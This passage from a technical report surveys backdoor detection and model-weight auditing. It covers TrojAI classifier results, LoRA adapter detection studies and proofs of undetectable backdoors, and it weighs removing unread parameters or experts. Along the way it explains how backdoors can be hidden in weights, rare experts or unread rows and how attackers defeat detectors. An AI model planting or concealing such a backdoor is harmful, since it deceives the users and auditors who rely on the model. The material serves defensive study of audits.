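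### Results on hidden test models

TrojAI was the largest test of these classifiers. Its evaluation team built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, ranging from very small networks to language models with nine billion parameters. The team released only models that met accuracy requirements, because a detector might otherwise learn to recognise poor training rather than backdoors.

In each round, competitors received labelled training models and submitted a detector as a self-contained program. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran it on hidden models, using servers with no internet connection, so competitors couldn't examine those models by hand or adjust the detector while it ran. They could submit again after seeing their score, though, which left some room for tuning a detector to the hidden models.

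The table shows results for a weight-statistics classifier from the International Computer Science Institute. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Cross-entropy measures the quality of the detector's predicted probabilities, and lower is better.

| Round | Task of the models | AUC | Cross-entropy |
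|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15 | Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 17 | Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18 | Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Most rounds took nine to fifty minutes for all the models together. The object detection round took about 34 hours because the classifier computed eigenvalues for many matrices.

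These results are strong in five of the seven rounds, but success in one malware round did not guarantee success in another. In the object detection round, trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input that activates the backdoor, reached an AUC of 0.93.

### Why some errors are very confident

For $N$ models with labels $y_i$ (1 for backdoored, 0 for clean) and stated probabilities $p_i$, the cross-entropy is

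$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big].$$

In the third malware round, the classifier ranked models better than chance, but its probabilities scored 0.97, which is worse than the 0.69 a detector would get by answering 50% for every model.

AUC depends only on how the detector ranks the models, so a few bad errors barely affect it. Suppose a detector scores 50 clean and 50 backdoored models. It gives the correct label a probability of 95% for 98 of them, but it gives the wrong label a probability of 99.9% for one clean model and one backdoored model. The AUC is still 0.96. Each of the two errors adds $-\ln 0.001\approx 6.9$ to the summed cross-entropy, and together they account for nearly three-quarters of it.

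A classifier that uses many statistics but was trained on few models is likely to make confident errors. It can often separate the training models perfectly, in which case fitting pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. A new model with unfamiliar statistics can then fall far on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

TrojAI eventually made AUC its main measure so that competitors would not lose points for poorly calibrated probabilities. That is reasonable in a competition, but an auditor with a single suspect model has no others to rank it against and needs a trustworthy probability.

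### A classifier that uses the weights directly

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, described an earlier method from the same competitions that did not use summary statistics. They asked whether a weighted sum of the individual weights could separate clean models from backdoored ones. They had noticed that the average weight norms of clean and backdoored image models overlapped almost completely, although one might expect a backdoored model to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger.

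Their detector works in four steps:

1. **Subtraction.** If all the models are fine-tunes of one public model, it subtracts that model's weights from each of them.
2. **Normalisation.** It divides each matrix by the standard deviation of its entries, so that a longer or stronger fine-tune doesn't look different merely because it changed everything more.
3. **Selection.** It keeps the 25 matrices that best separate the labelled models, and then the 1,000 individual weights that do so best.
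4. **Classification.** It fits a logistic regression to those weights.

With the same settings in every round, the detector reached AUCs of 0.96 and 0.99 in two image rounds, 1.00 and 0.89 in the reinforcement learning rounds, and 0.97 in the language round. It matched or beat the best rival in three of these five rounds, although rivals generally tailored their methods to each round. Without subtraction, the AUC in the language round fell to 0.90.

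The position of each weight in a matrix depends on the arbitrary order of the hidden units, so Huster and colleagues also tried sorting the entries of each matrix by value. This removes the effect of that order but also discards the weights' original positions.

| Network and task | Starting weights | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, digits | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
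| ResNet, small photographs (10 classes) | random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, street scenes | pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, street scenes | pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Fine-tunes of one model largely keep its order, so sorting throws away useful information. Models that started from different random weights have no common order, and the unsorted detector did little better than guessing on most of them. The reinforcement learning models also started from random weights, but sorting made almost no difference for them.

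The detector depends heavily on the models it is trained on, and it generally needed about 50 labelled models of the same architecture. In an earlier language round with about 23 labelled models per classifier, many classifiers did poorly. Adding the released test models to the training set brought the average AUC to only 0.77.

The training models also have to resemble the model being tested. In the object detection round, where the hidden models had different triggers and a different distribution from the training models, the AUC was 0.52. But a detector can sometimes work on a new trigger. On small clothing classifiers, a sorted detector trained on one trigger recognised another with AUCs of 0.83 to 1.00.

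### Spare capacity and model size

Reese and colleagues suggest that backdoors are harder to find in models with more capacity than their task needs. A backdoor should visibly disturb a network that needs nearly all its weights for its main task. In a network with many redundant weights, however, small changes scattered across them could add up to a backdoor while each looks like ordinary variation.

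Simple arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Suppose a trigger gives each of a neuron's $n$ inputs the value $a$, and the backdoor needs the neuron's total to rise by $c$. If training spreads the change evenly, each weight changes by $c/(na)$, and the whole change has length $c/(a\sqrt n)$. If ordinary differences between models have standard deviation $s$ per weight, their length is about $s\sqrt n$. The ratio of the two is

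$$\frac{c/(a\sqrt n)}{s\sqrt n}=\frac{c}{a\,s\,n}.$$

Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 makes the change 100 times smaller relative to the background. This is only an illustration, because real triggers excite inputs unevenly.

Spare capacity consists of redundant weights, which take part in every computation, unlike the unread parameters that an inventory lists. Tests constrain redundant weights only loosely, because other weights can compensate for changes to them.

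The programme's most direct evidence is that detection accuracy fell as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. Reese and colleagues name two confounders. Larger models yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more training models to avoid overfitting. Architectures also differ in how clearly they show a backdoor, and ResNet-style networks may show it more clearly than VGG networks, another type of image model.

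The number of labelled models also shrank as models grew. A round with small sentiment classifiers had 1,656 training models, but the two detection rounds with large language models had 12 and 11. No weight classifier could learn much from so few models, however much spare capacity they had. The detectors that reached an AUC of 1.00 on the first of those two rounds did so by running the models.

Huster and colleagues found some support for the hypothesis in a question-answering task. Their detector did better on DistilBERT and Electra than on RoBERTa, which is more complex, though the three models also differ in their training. The results on clothing classifiers are evidence against the hypothesis. Without sorting, the detector did worst on the higher-capacity network, but after sorting, 20 training models were enough for an AUC above 0.95 on both designs. At least in that case, the difficulty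 seems to have come from the order of the hidden units rather than from spare capacity.

The programme also measured how fully networks use their neurons by running inputs and recording which combinations of neurons switch on. In very small networks, making the trigger region 2.25 times larger made the change in this measure about 2.3 times larger. On a harder dataset with a spiral pattern, the backdoor shifted the measure by about 0.03, while retraining the same network could shift it by about 0.46.

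A larger study of traffic-sign models found utilisation values in three backdoored networks that were missing from a clean one. The difference could be ordinary variation, since the study compared them with only one clean network. Both studies concern how a backdoor uses capacity, and neither is good evidence about whether backdoors are harder to detect in larger models.

The hypothesis is therefore plausible but not established. There is stronger evidence that weight classifiers have worked best on small models with many labelled examples.

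### Adapters

LoRA adapters suit this approach because they are small and widely shared, and an auditor can train hundreds of them with little compute. Two studies from 2026 report perfect detection, but they differ on which statistics reveal a backdoor.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that make a language model flag hostile instructions in text. The backdoored ones wave such text through when it begins with a particular citation. Lelle measured the typical size of the product $B_mA_m$ that an adapter adds to each matrix $m$:

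$$n_m=\frac{\lVert B_mA_m\rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the dimensions of the matrix. The best statistic was the standard deviation of $n_m$ across the 196 matrices. On Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters it was higher in all 30 backdoored adapters than in any of the four clean ones, for an AUC of 1.00.

Four clean adapters are too few to set a reliable threshold. If the threshold is the highest of four clean values, a fifth clean adapter has a one in five chance of exceeding it. The gap between the two groups was also narrow, about a third as wide as the range of the clean values.

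On the seven-billion-parameter version, the AUC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The random seed affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. This fits the spare-capacity hypothesis, but weaker backdoors may explain part of the fall. Six of the 19 backdoored adapters at the larger size were trained on only three or five poisoned examples, and their average attack success rates were 6% and 26%. At the smaller size, even the weakest groups averaged about 31%.

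The larger model also needed fewer poisoned examples. Attack success averaged 96% with 15 examples, whereas the smaller model needed about 23 to exceed 90% reliably. A backdoor that needs less training may leave a smaller trace, whether or not the model has redundant weights that could conceal it.

Thresholds didn't carry over between adapters of different rank, which is the number of directions an adapter can use. The threshold for rank 16 flagged none of the backdoored adapters at rank 8 and all of the clean ones at rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's configuration, so calibrating a separate threshold for each rank solves this. On a Llama model, Lelle's best statistic dropped to an AUC of 0.56, while several others reached 1.00. That comparison used six adapters, and any one statistic has at least a 10% chance of separating six adapters perfectly by luck.

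A check that ran the adapters on a set of probe phrases transferred better to the larger model. With its threshold from the smaller model, it flagged all six backdoored adapters that Lelle tried there and did not flag the clean one.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger population, training a separate classifier for each of three model families on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each classifier used five statistics from each of four attention matrices in one late layer: the largest singular value, the norm, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values, and the kurtosis. In every family, the classifier made no errors on 50 clean and 50 backdoored held-out adapters.

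With no errors among 50 adapters, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three. The test set was also similar to the training set, with the same two types of trigger and the same poisoning rates. The adapters seem to change only a single layer, so any trace of the backdoor had to be in that layer, whereas ordinary adapters change many layers. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

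In this study, statistics of concentration and shape were the most informative. The norm alone was among the weakest, with average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.61. Lelle found almost the reverse. Norms worked well on the smaller Qwen model, while measures of whether a few singular values dominate were close to chance.

The choice of clean adapters may explain the difference. Lelle's clean and backdoored adapters all did the same job, so a small increase in size stood out. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues included clean adapters for eight datasets, from mathematics to code. The size of an update probably varies more between tasks than between clean and backdoored versions of one task. An auditor should therefore choose statistics using clean models as varied as the models being audited.

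Auditors can train populations of this size for adapters, but they could hardly train 50 copies of a model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro from scratch. The approach is therefore realistic only for small models and fine-tunes.

### What a label leaves out

A weight classifier's label gives an auditor little to act on. Reese and colleagues note that these classifiers provide a probability but no explicit evidence, such as the trigger itself. Trigger inversion produces a candidate input that someone can test, and methods for reading a fine-tune's weight difference can sometimes suggest a trigger word or describe the changed behaviour.

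The statistics that determine a model's label also don't reliably show where the backdoor is. In Lelle's adapters, the gate projection, a feed-forward matrix, grew most in the backdoored group. Lelle then ran one backdoored adapter while replacing the outputs of chosen matrices with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the gate projection's outputs in four neighbouring layers cut the attack success rate from 73% to 10% at best. Doing the same for the down projection, which had grown less, cut it to 3%.

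In image classifiers, the weights can also suggest which class the attacker targeted. During training, each triggered image pushes the target class's final-layer row towards that image's features, so the row can end up looking unlike the others. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines several such signs, because in some networks training raises the class's bias term instead of its weights. On a benchmark with more than 5,000 backdoored classifiers, the method caught 97.17% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones. It also names the suspected target class. A backdoor in a language model can produce varied passages of text, so it need not favour any single output row.

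Even with error rates this low, most flags would be false alarms if backdoors are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 models had a backdoor, the method would flag about 97 backdoored models and 949 clean ones, so about one flag in eleven would be correct.

Whole-matrix statistics are especially poor at detecting changes to the parameters that an inventory lists as unread. Doubling the length of one row in a table of 128,256 equally long rows raises the table's norm by about 0.001%, while the best statistic in Lelle's clean adapters varied by nearly 3% between seeds. An auditor who suspects single rows should compare them one by one, as described earlier, rather than rely on a whole-model classifier.

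A label also doesn't indicate whether a model has capabilities that nobody planted. The classifier learns to separate models with a planted backdoor from models without one, and both groups share whatever capabilities the original training produced. It could correctly label a model clean even if some of the experts that evaluations never use held hazardous biological knowledge from that training.

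## What a clean audit does and does not rule out

A clean audit supports some exact claims, which hold whatever an attacker did to the model. It also supports estimates, which hold only for the kinds of model and backdoor on which the method has been tested. No static audit can show that a model has no hidden capability, although that is the claim most people would like.

### From exact claims to unavailable ones

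| Claim | Strength | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No permitted input reads this row | exact | the recorded tokenizer, software and limits |
| These weights equal the reference model's | exact | a genuine, trusted reference model |
| Nobody trained this row | exact if it matches a trusted copy of its starting values, otherwise an inference | nobody having disguised the row |
| The fine-tune has no backdoor of a tested kind | statistical | similar models and backdoors, and no adaptive attacker |
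| The model has no hidden capability | unavailable | |

The exact claims are narrow, but they don't get weaker when the attacker knows the method, because an auditor who compares every bit will detect any changed number. The statistical claims can fail against such an attacker. Khilar's trigger ranking, for instance, failed on every model whose attacker had trained against it.

Even if the audited weights exactly match the reference model's, they could still be harmful, and the layers before them could have been changed.

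### What a flag or a clearance is worth

Bulut's language-model reviewer, which read a summary of each fine-tune's weight difference, flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. Suppose that 1% of the models submitted to an auditor have a backdoor of the kind Bulut tested. The share of flagged models that really have one is then

$$\frac{0.01\times\frac{40}{47}}{0.01\times\frac{40}{47}+0.99\times\frac{7}{320}}\approx 28\%.$$

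Out of 100,000 submitted models, the reviewer would flag about 851 of the 1,000 backdoored ones and 2,166 of the 99,000 clean ones. Most flagged models would be clean, so a flag justifies a closer look but not an accusation. The reviewer would clear the other 149 backdoored models along with 96,834 clean ones, so a clearance lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.15%.

Both rates come from fairly small samples. If both were at the pessimistic ends of their 95% confidence intervals, 14% of flagged models and 0.29% of cleared ones would have a backdoor. At the optimistic ends, the figures would be 47% and 0.08%.

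This holds only for the tested kind of backdoor. The same reviewer flagged none of 12 models whose backdoor changed a single character of a web address. If every backdoored model in the pool had that kind of backdoor and the reviewer missed them all, the audit would remove only clean models. A cleared model would then have a 1.02% chance of containing a backdoor, slightly higher than before the audit.

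The 1% is also the auditor's assumption, and it may not stay the same for each kind of backdoor. Attackers who learn which kinds an audit catches have a reason to use the others.

### The detection game

Better methods could improve these rates, but for some networks there are proofs that no efficient method can work. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, set out the problem as a game. A challenger flips a coin and gives the auditor either a model from a distribution of clean models or a backdoored one. The auditor sees every weight and knows the general method of attack, but not the trigger. The auditor then guesses which kind of model it is, with an advantage of

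$$\mathrm{Adv}=\big|\,2\Pr[\text{correct guess}]-1\,\big|.$$

An auditor's advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if the advantage of every auditor with a realistic (polynomial) amount of computing time shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider. It is statistically undetectable if the same holds even for auditors with unlimited computing power.

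These limits also apply to finding triggers because, as Khilar points out, an auditor who recovers a candidate trigger can detect the backdoor by checking it.

### Networks with random features

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved the first results of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, describe one of the constructions, a network with a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its own vector of random numbers, and the developer tunes only one threshold at the output. The two kinds of network differ in how those vectors $g_i$ arise:

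$$\text{clean: } g_i\sim\mathcal N(0,I_d),\qquad \text{backdoored: } g_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\,I_d+\theta\,\nu\nu^{\top}).$$

In the backdoored network, the vectors vary a little more along a secret direction $\nu$, which has only a few non-zero entries. The number $\theta$ sets how much more. Somebody who knows $\nu$ can use it to push inputs towards a chosen answer.

An auditor who knew $\nu$ could measure the spread along it. An auditor who doesn't know it faces sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of deciding whether some unknown direction with few non-zero entries has extra spread. There are too many such directions to try one by one. Researchers believe no efficient method exists, because one would also solve the planted clique problem, which asks whether a random network of nodes contains a hidden group that are all connected to one another. A second version of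 the construction uses random Fourier features, which are waves of random frequency, and relies on the hardness of a different problem, Continuous Learning With Errors.

The architecture is very different from a modern model's, since training never adjusts the hidden layer. The backdoor may also give its holder little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that Goldwasser and colleagues did not compare it with what someone could do without the secret. In the version based on Continuous Learning With Errors, such a person can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more strongly than the backdoor does.

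Goldwasser and colleagues also described a backdoor that responds only to inputs carrying a valid digital signature. No efficient tester can find it by running the model. Eggen and colleagues report that the signature check is easy to find in the weights, so a static audit is better for detecting this backdoor than any feasible amount of testing.

### When unlimited computing power does not help

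Bogdanov and colleagues proved statistical undetectability for a class of deeper networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix $A$ that compresses $n$ input numbers to a much smaller number $m$ and stays fixed during training. The remaining layers must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they stretch or shrink the difference between two inputs by at most a limited factor. The inputs must be whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel values.

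The backdoor is a secret vector $z$, with entries of $+1$ and $-1$, for which $Az$ is almost zero. For any input $x$,

$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax,$$

so the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for $x$ and $x+z$ and produce nearly the same output. The holder of $z$ can make two quite different inputs look alike to the model, for instance to slip something past a sensitive detection system.

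A clean matrix $A$ already has vectors $z$ for which every entry of $Az$ is small, because there are $2^n$ candidates for $z$ and $Az$ has only $m$ entries. A dishonest trainer knows one of these vectors, having chosen it together with the matrix. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find a vector that makes $Az$ nearly as small. An auditor with unlimited time could find one by trying every candidate, but this would not prove dishonesty, because honest models have such vectors too.

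Ignoring logarithmic and constant factors, the auditor's advantage is at most $\sqrt{m/n}$. If the first layer compressed a million numbers ($n$) to a thousand ($m$), this bound would be about 0.03, and the best possible auditor would guess correctly about 52% of the time.

The guarantee is much weaker in the published demonstration. That network compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, for which $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure for such sizes to future work. In another experiment, they compressed 100 numbers to 10, 20 or 30, and the planted vector gave a result more than a hundred million times smaller than the best result from three search algorithms. They acknowledge that statistical undetectability no longer holds when the planted result is so small, but consider it plausible, though unproven, that efficient tests would still fail.

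The conditions also exclude most current models. Any later layer that compresses its input violates the second condition, which is why the demonstration network outputs long vectors describing images rather than one of ten labels. The theorem also doesn't show that somebody could hide a new skill this way, because the backdoor provides pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs.

### Extensions to modern networks: proof and conjecture

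Choudhary and colleagues extended the sparse PCA argument to pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. Their attack adds a sparse secret signal to the network's final fully connected layers and covers it with random noise. They prove that detecting the signal is as hard as sparse PCA if the original classifier classifies nearly all inputs by a clear margin.

The weak point is what Choudhary and colleagues count as a clean model. In their version of the game, the auditor compares the backdoored network with the original weights plus the same kind of noise, not with the original weights. Eggen and colleagues object that such noisy weights don't occur naturally. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection, arguing that the noise leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, so any sound detector should pass the noisy version. They sometimes write that predictions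 are unchanged for every input, but they prove it only for inputs with a clear margin. In their measurements, the original and noisy classifiers agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of inputs.

An auditor with the original weights would see immediately that somebody had changed the final layers. The proof implies only that the auditor couldn't tell plain noise from noise that hides a backdoor. If the supplier says the model is an exact copy, unexplained noise is enough to disprove that.

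The proof also describes what happens as layers become wider, but gives no figure for a network of a particular size. Choudhary and colleagues explain that such a figure would require an explicit version of the planted clique conjecture, which nobody has stated. The backdoor reduced accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points in the vision transformers, but by between seven and nine points in ResNet-18, a common image network.

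Eggen and colleagues strengthen a direction that a trained network already uses to separate two classes. They conjecture, but do not prove, that an auditor could not tell the result from ordinary learning. Their claim covers only auditors who have no clean model for comparison and can't train one. Part of their trigger's success also comes from ordinary weaknesses in image classifiers. In five of the 16 settings they tested, it fooled the clean network at least 80% of the time.

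Unlike these two studies, two earlier ones cover language models. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs that do the same thing so that nobody can efficiently tell them apart. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this method is far from practical, and that even the honest models in the proof must contain scrambled circuits. An auditor who found such a circuit in an ordinary language model would have good reason to be suspicious.

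In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues use cryptographic functions to build backdoors into a language model's weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient auditor can find an input that activates such a backdoor, even with access to the weights, but the construction is not fully undetectable. An auditor might therefore notice something unusual in the weights without being able to find out what activates it.

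### The reply from learnability

The attackers in these proofs write weights directly or control the random numbers that go into them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who works only through training examples can't achieve the same kind of secrecy. (Khilar cites this paper under the title *Training-based backdoors are not cryptographic*.)

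Let $V(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. Kaneko calls this rule the verifier. The attacker uses $V$ to label a set of examples $S$ and trains a model on them. Let $B$ be a program that runs the trained model on $x$ and reports whether the planted behaviour appeared. Then

$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)$$

is a program that has learned $V$ from examples. If the model misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and misfires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, the program's overall error is

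$$\Pr[h_S(x)\neq V(x)]=\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0].$$

A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker could therefore repeat the training and get an equally good copy of the rule. The attacker also can't use poisoned examples to teach a model a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples, such as checking a signature with a secret key.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers and two kinds of secret rule. The easy rule asked whether the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in training, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy on new sequences, and models trained by the defender reached 85–93%. The hard rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both the backdoored models and the defender's models stayed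 near chance, at about 50%. Kaneko acknowledges that 16 numbers are too few for real cryptographic security, so the experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails on such a rule, but not that every algorithm would.

The proof is short and sound, but it is of limited help to an auditor. It assumes the defender has a representative set of inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which an auditor lacks. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply one. In one experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to be present, and the defender got labels by running the backdoored model on inputs suggested by an existing search method. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger had one or two strings, but with ten strings most attempts failed, even with 10,000 examples.

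Reconstructing the rule is also different from finding a trigger. Anyone who can run the suspect and recognise the bad behaviour can already compute $V$ for a given input, but the auditor wants to find an input for which $V$ equals 1. A rule such as "the text contains this phrase" is easy to learn from labelled examples, but the phrase can be very hard to guess without them.

A clean audit also doesn't rule out memorised triggers. On the hard rule, the backdoored models distinguished the triggers they had trained on from the other training sequences with 82–87% accuracy, averaged over the two groups, so at least 64% of those triggers must have worked. Kaneko counts these backdoors as failures because they don't extend to new triggers, but an attacker who kept the training list could still use many of the triggers on it.

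Finally, the theorem requires that knowledge of the trigger enter training only through the labels. The attacker who defeated Khilar's method without any tradeoff also put the trigger into the training objective, so the theorem doesn't cover that attack. The backdoor may still be detectable, but the learnability argument doesn't guarantee it.

A useful part of Kaneko's result survives these objections. Someone who can only add labelled examples to a developer's training data can't install a general rule as strong as a cryptographic lock. Khilar sees the successful recoveries of ordinary triggers as an example of this.

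### A bound based on flexibility

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study a stronger attacker, who chooses the backdoored function directly but must stay within a given class of functions. The attacker changes the function's answer on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, while changing the answers to at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. The defender sees the function and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. Khilar gives the defender's best achievable confidence as

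$$\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon)\big).$$

$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. $\Theta$ omits a constant factor.

The defender does well when the product of the class's flexibility and the fraction of inputs changed is small, but can only guess at random once it is large. A rigid class has few functions that differ on one input and agree almost everywhere else, so the attacker has few to choose from. For the same reason, a smaller $\varepsilon$ helps the defender here, whereas a rare trigger is harder for a tester to find. If a language model's flexibility were about eight billion, one for each parameter of a mid-sized model, the bound would guarantee better than random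 guessing only if the attacker changed the answers to at most roughly one in ten billion ordinary inputs.

That bound ignores computing time. According to Kaneko's summary of the results for realistic computing time, an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. For the class of all reasonably sized circuits, indistinguishability obfuscation makes an efficient defence impossible. Decision trees are a favourable case, because the defender can succeed by examining the tree without running it on any input.

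This game corresponds to a monitor that checks each input during use, not to an audit before release. The positive results also assume that the trigger is drawn at random, so they don't automatically apply to an attacker who deliberately picks a token that nobody uses.

### Rare rows, experts and shared weights

None of these theorems covers lookup tables, and an attacker can hide little about when a single-token row is read. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens gives only 128,256 such conditions, and an auditor can list them all, so no cryptographic assumption could hide them. An auditor can also list the 9.8 billion possible two-token sequences in the n-gram memory described earlier, but the roughly $10^{20}$ four-token sequences are too many to list. The effect of a changed row remains uncertain, because an auditor has only statistical evidence and hints from neighbouring rows. If a backdoor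 requires a rare token together with some other feature, it also depends on the shared layers, so the list of tokens wouldn't fully describe its trigger.

For experts, the condition is harder to state because it depends on the earlier layers. The closest proof, by Choudhary and colleagues, concerns fully connected layers, which experts also consist of. But the layers in their proof are at the end of an image classifier and run on every input. Whether somebody could hide a change equally well in a rarely selected expert is an open question.

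Experts can also hold hazardous knowledge from ordinary training, such as the biology that Jin and colleagues moved into added experts. In all the games above, a model is clean if nobody planted a trigger in it, so neither the impossibility results nor the learnability reply shows whether an auditor could find such knowledge.

The impossibility results are most relevant to shared weights, because the backdoors they describe are in layers that every input uses. They don't show that an audit of a normally trained language model must fail. Bogdanov and colleagues require a fixed random layer where such a model has a trained embedding table, and the model's layers are not the classifier layers that Choudhary and colleagues studied. But if the cryptographic assumptions are correct, no efficient audit can work for every kind of network, so an auditor would need to argue separately that a method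 works for the kind of network being audited.

For a fine-tune, the most relevant theorem depends on what the attacker could do. If a trusted developer did the training and an outsider could only add labelled examples, Kaneko's result rules out new triggers that follow a cryptographic rule, but not an ordinary secret phrase. The result gives no assurance about finished weights delivered by a supplier, who could have edited them by hand. The weights alone don't reliably show which case applies, so the auditor needs evidence about who controlled the training.

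## Removing, testing or reporting what the audit finds

There are four ways to handle a parameter that the audit flags: remove it, block the inputs that make the model use it, test it deliberately, or accept and report it. The choice depends mainly on whether the evaluation used the parameter. Removing a parameter that the evaluation never used can't change any existing test result, but removing one that it did use can damage the model.

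### Removing unread parameters

By the independence argument, changing unread weights cannot change a test output. An auditor can therefore set them all to zero and keep every score. Before the removal, the scores were consistent with an enormous number of models that differed only in their unread weights. Afterwards, the deployed model and the tested model are the same for that component. The auditor does not need to work out whether an erased row held noise, a rare surname or part of a backdoor.

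Setting a token's row to zero doesn't show how the model will handle that token, because nobody has tested a row of zeros either. Copying the row from a trusted base model is likely to disturb users less. Another option is to delete the token from the tokenizer, which then spells the same text with smaller tokens that the tests are more likely to have covered. This is safe if no later merge builds on the token. If such a token never appeared in the test text, its merge was never used there, so deleting it doesn't change how the tokenizer splits that text.

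The output table needs more care, because every prediction uses all of it. If an auditor erases only the input row, the model can still generate the token and then read the erased row. Software can forbid the token, but that multiplies every other token's probability by $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the forbidden token had. If the model always picks the most likely token, answers that never contained the forbidden token stay the same, but sampled answers might change. In a tied model, zeroing the row would change every prediction, so the auditor should leave it in place and make it unreachable as an input.

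The auditor can delete an unread expert's parameters and its row in the router. In a router such as Qwen3.6's, this doesn't change the model's output, because the scores of unselected experts don't affect the weights of the selected ones. Some routers instead weight each selected expert by its share among all the experts, as in the formula in *Generic Expert Coverage for Pruning Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Deleting a row from such a router would slightly raise the weights of all the other experts, so the auditor should keep the row and erase only the expert's parameters.

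### Checking the removal

Jha deleted up to three-quarters of the experts in two open models, and tested the deletion code on small synthetic models with the same structure. Deleting no experts had to reproduce the original model's output scores exactly, and deleting some had to give the same scores as masking those experts in the original model's router. Jha also compared the surviving weights byte by byte with the originals.

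These checks catch programming errors, but they don't show that a deletion was harmless. A model that has lost vital experts will still match the original when the same experts are masked there. For unread parameters, the evaluator should also run the complete test set on both the original and the edited model. Any difference larger than rounding error means the original model did read a deleted parameter on some input, so the inventory is wrong.

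The evaluator should also confirm that the edit is in the file that people will deploy. Jha twice found that an experiment meant to measure a repaired model had silently measured the unrepaired one. In one case a later step had pruned the model again, and in the other, rounding had erased the repair's small updates.

### What removal costs

Removing parameters can hurt users even when test scores stay the same. Chen and colleagues' counts, for example, suggest that answering questions about little-known people relies partly on n-gram rows that a large sample of ordinary text never reaches. Erasing all such rows would leave the developer's scores on that text unchanged but would probably make the model worse at obscure facts.

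Removing experts that the tests did use, even rarely, is riskier. *BadMoE* planted backdoors in two experts of a single layer and then tried two defences that need no knowledge of the trigger. One deleted rarely used experts from every layer. The other kept all the weights but sent the least-used experts' tokens to the router's next choice. The table shows the results for a backdoor that makes the model insult the user and for two unrelated tasks. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

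| Model | Measure | No defence | Deletion | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Attack success rate | 100% | 0% | 18% |
| Mixtral | Product classification accuracy | 74.8% | 46.3% | 56.3% |
| Mixtral | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | 38.2 | 29.8 | 36.0 |
| OLMoE | Attack success rate | 100% | 0% | 0.5% |
| OLMoE | Product classification accuracy | 52.0% | 24.0% | 47.0% |
| OLMoE | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | 31.6 | 5.9 | 22.1 |

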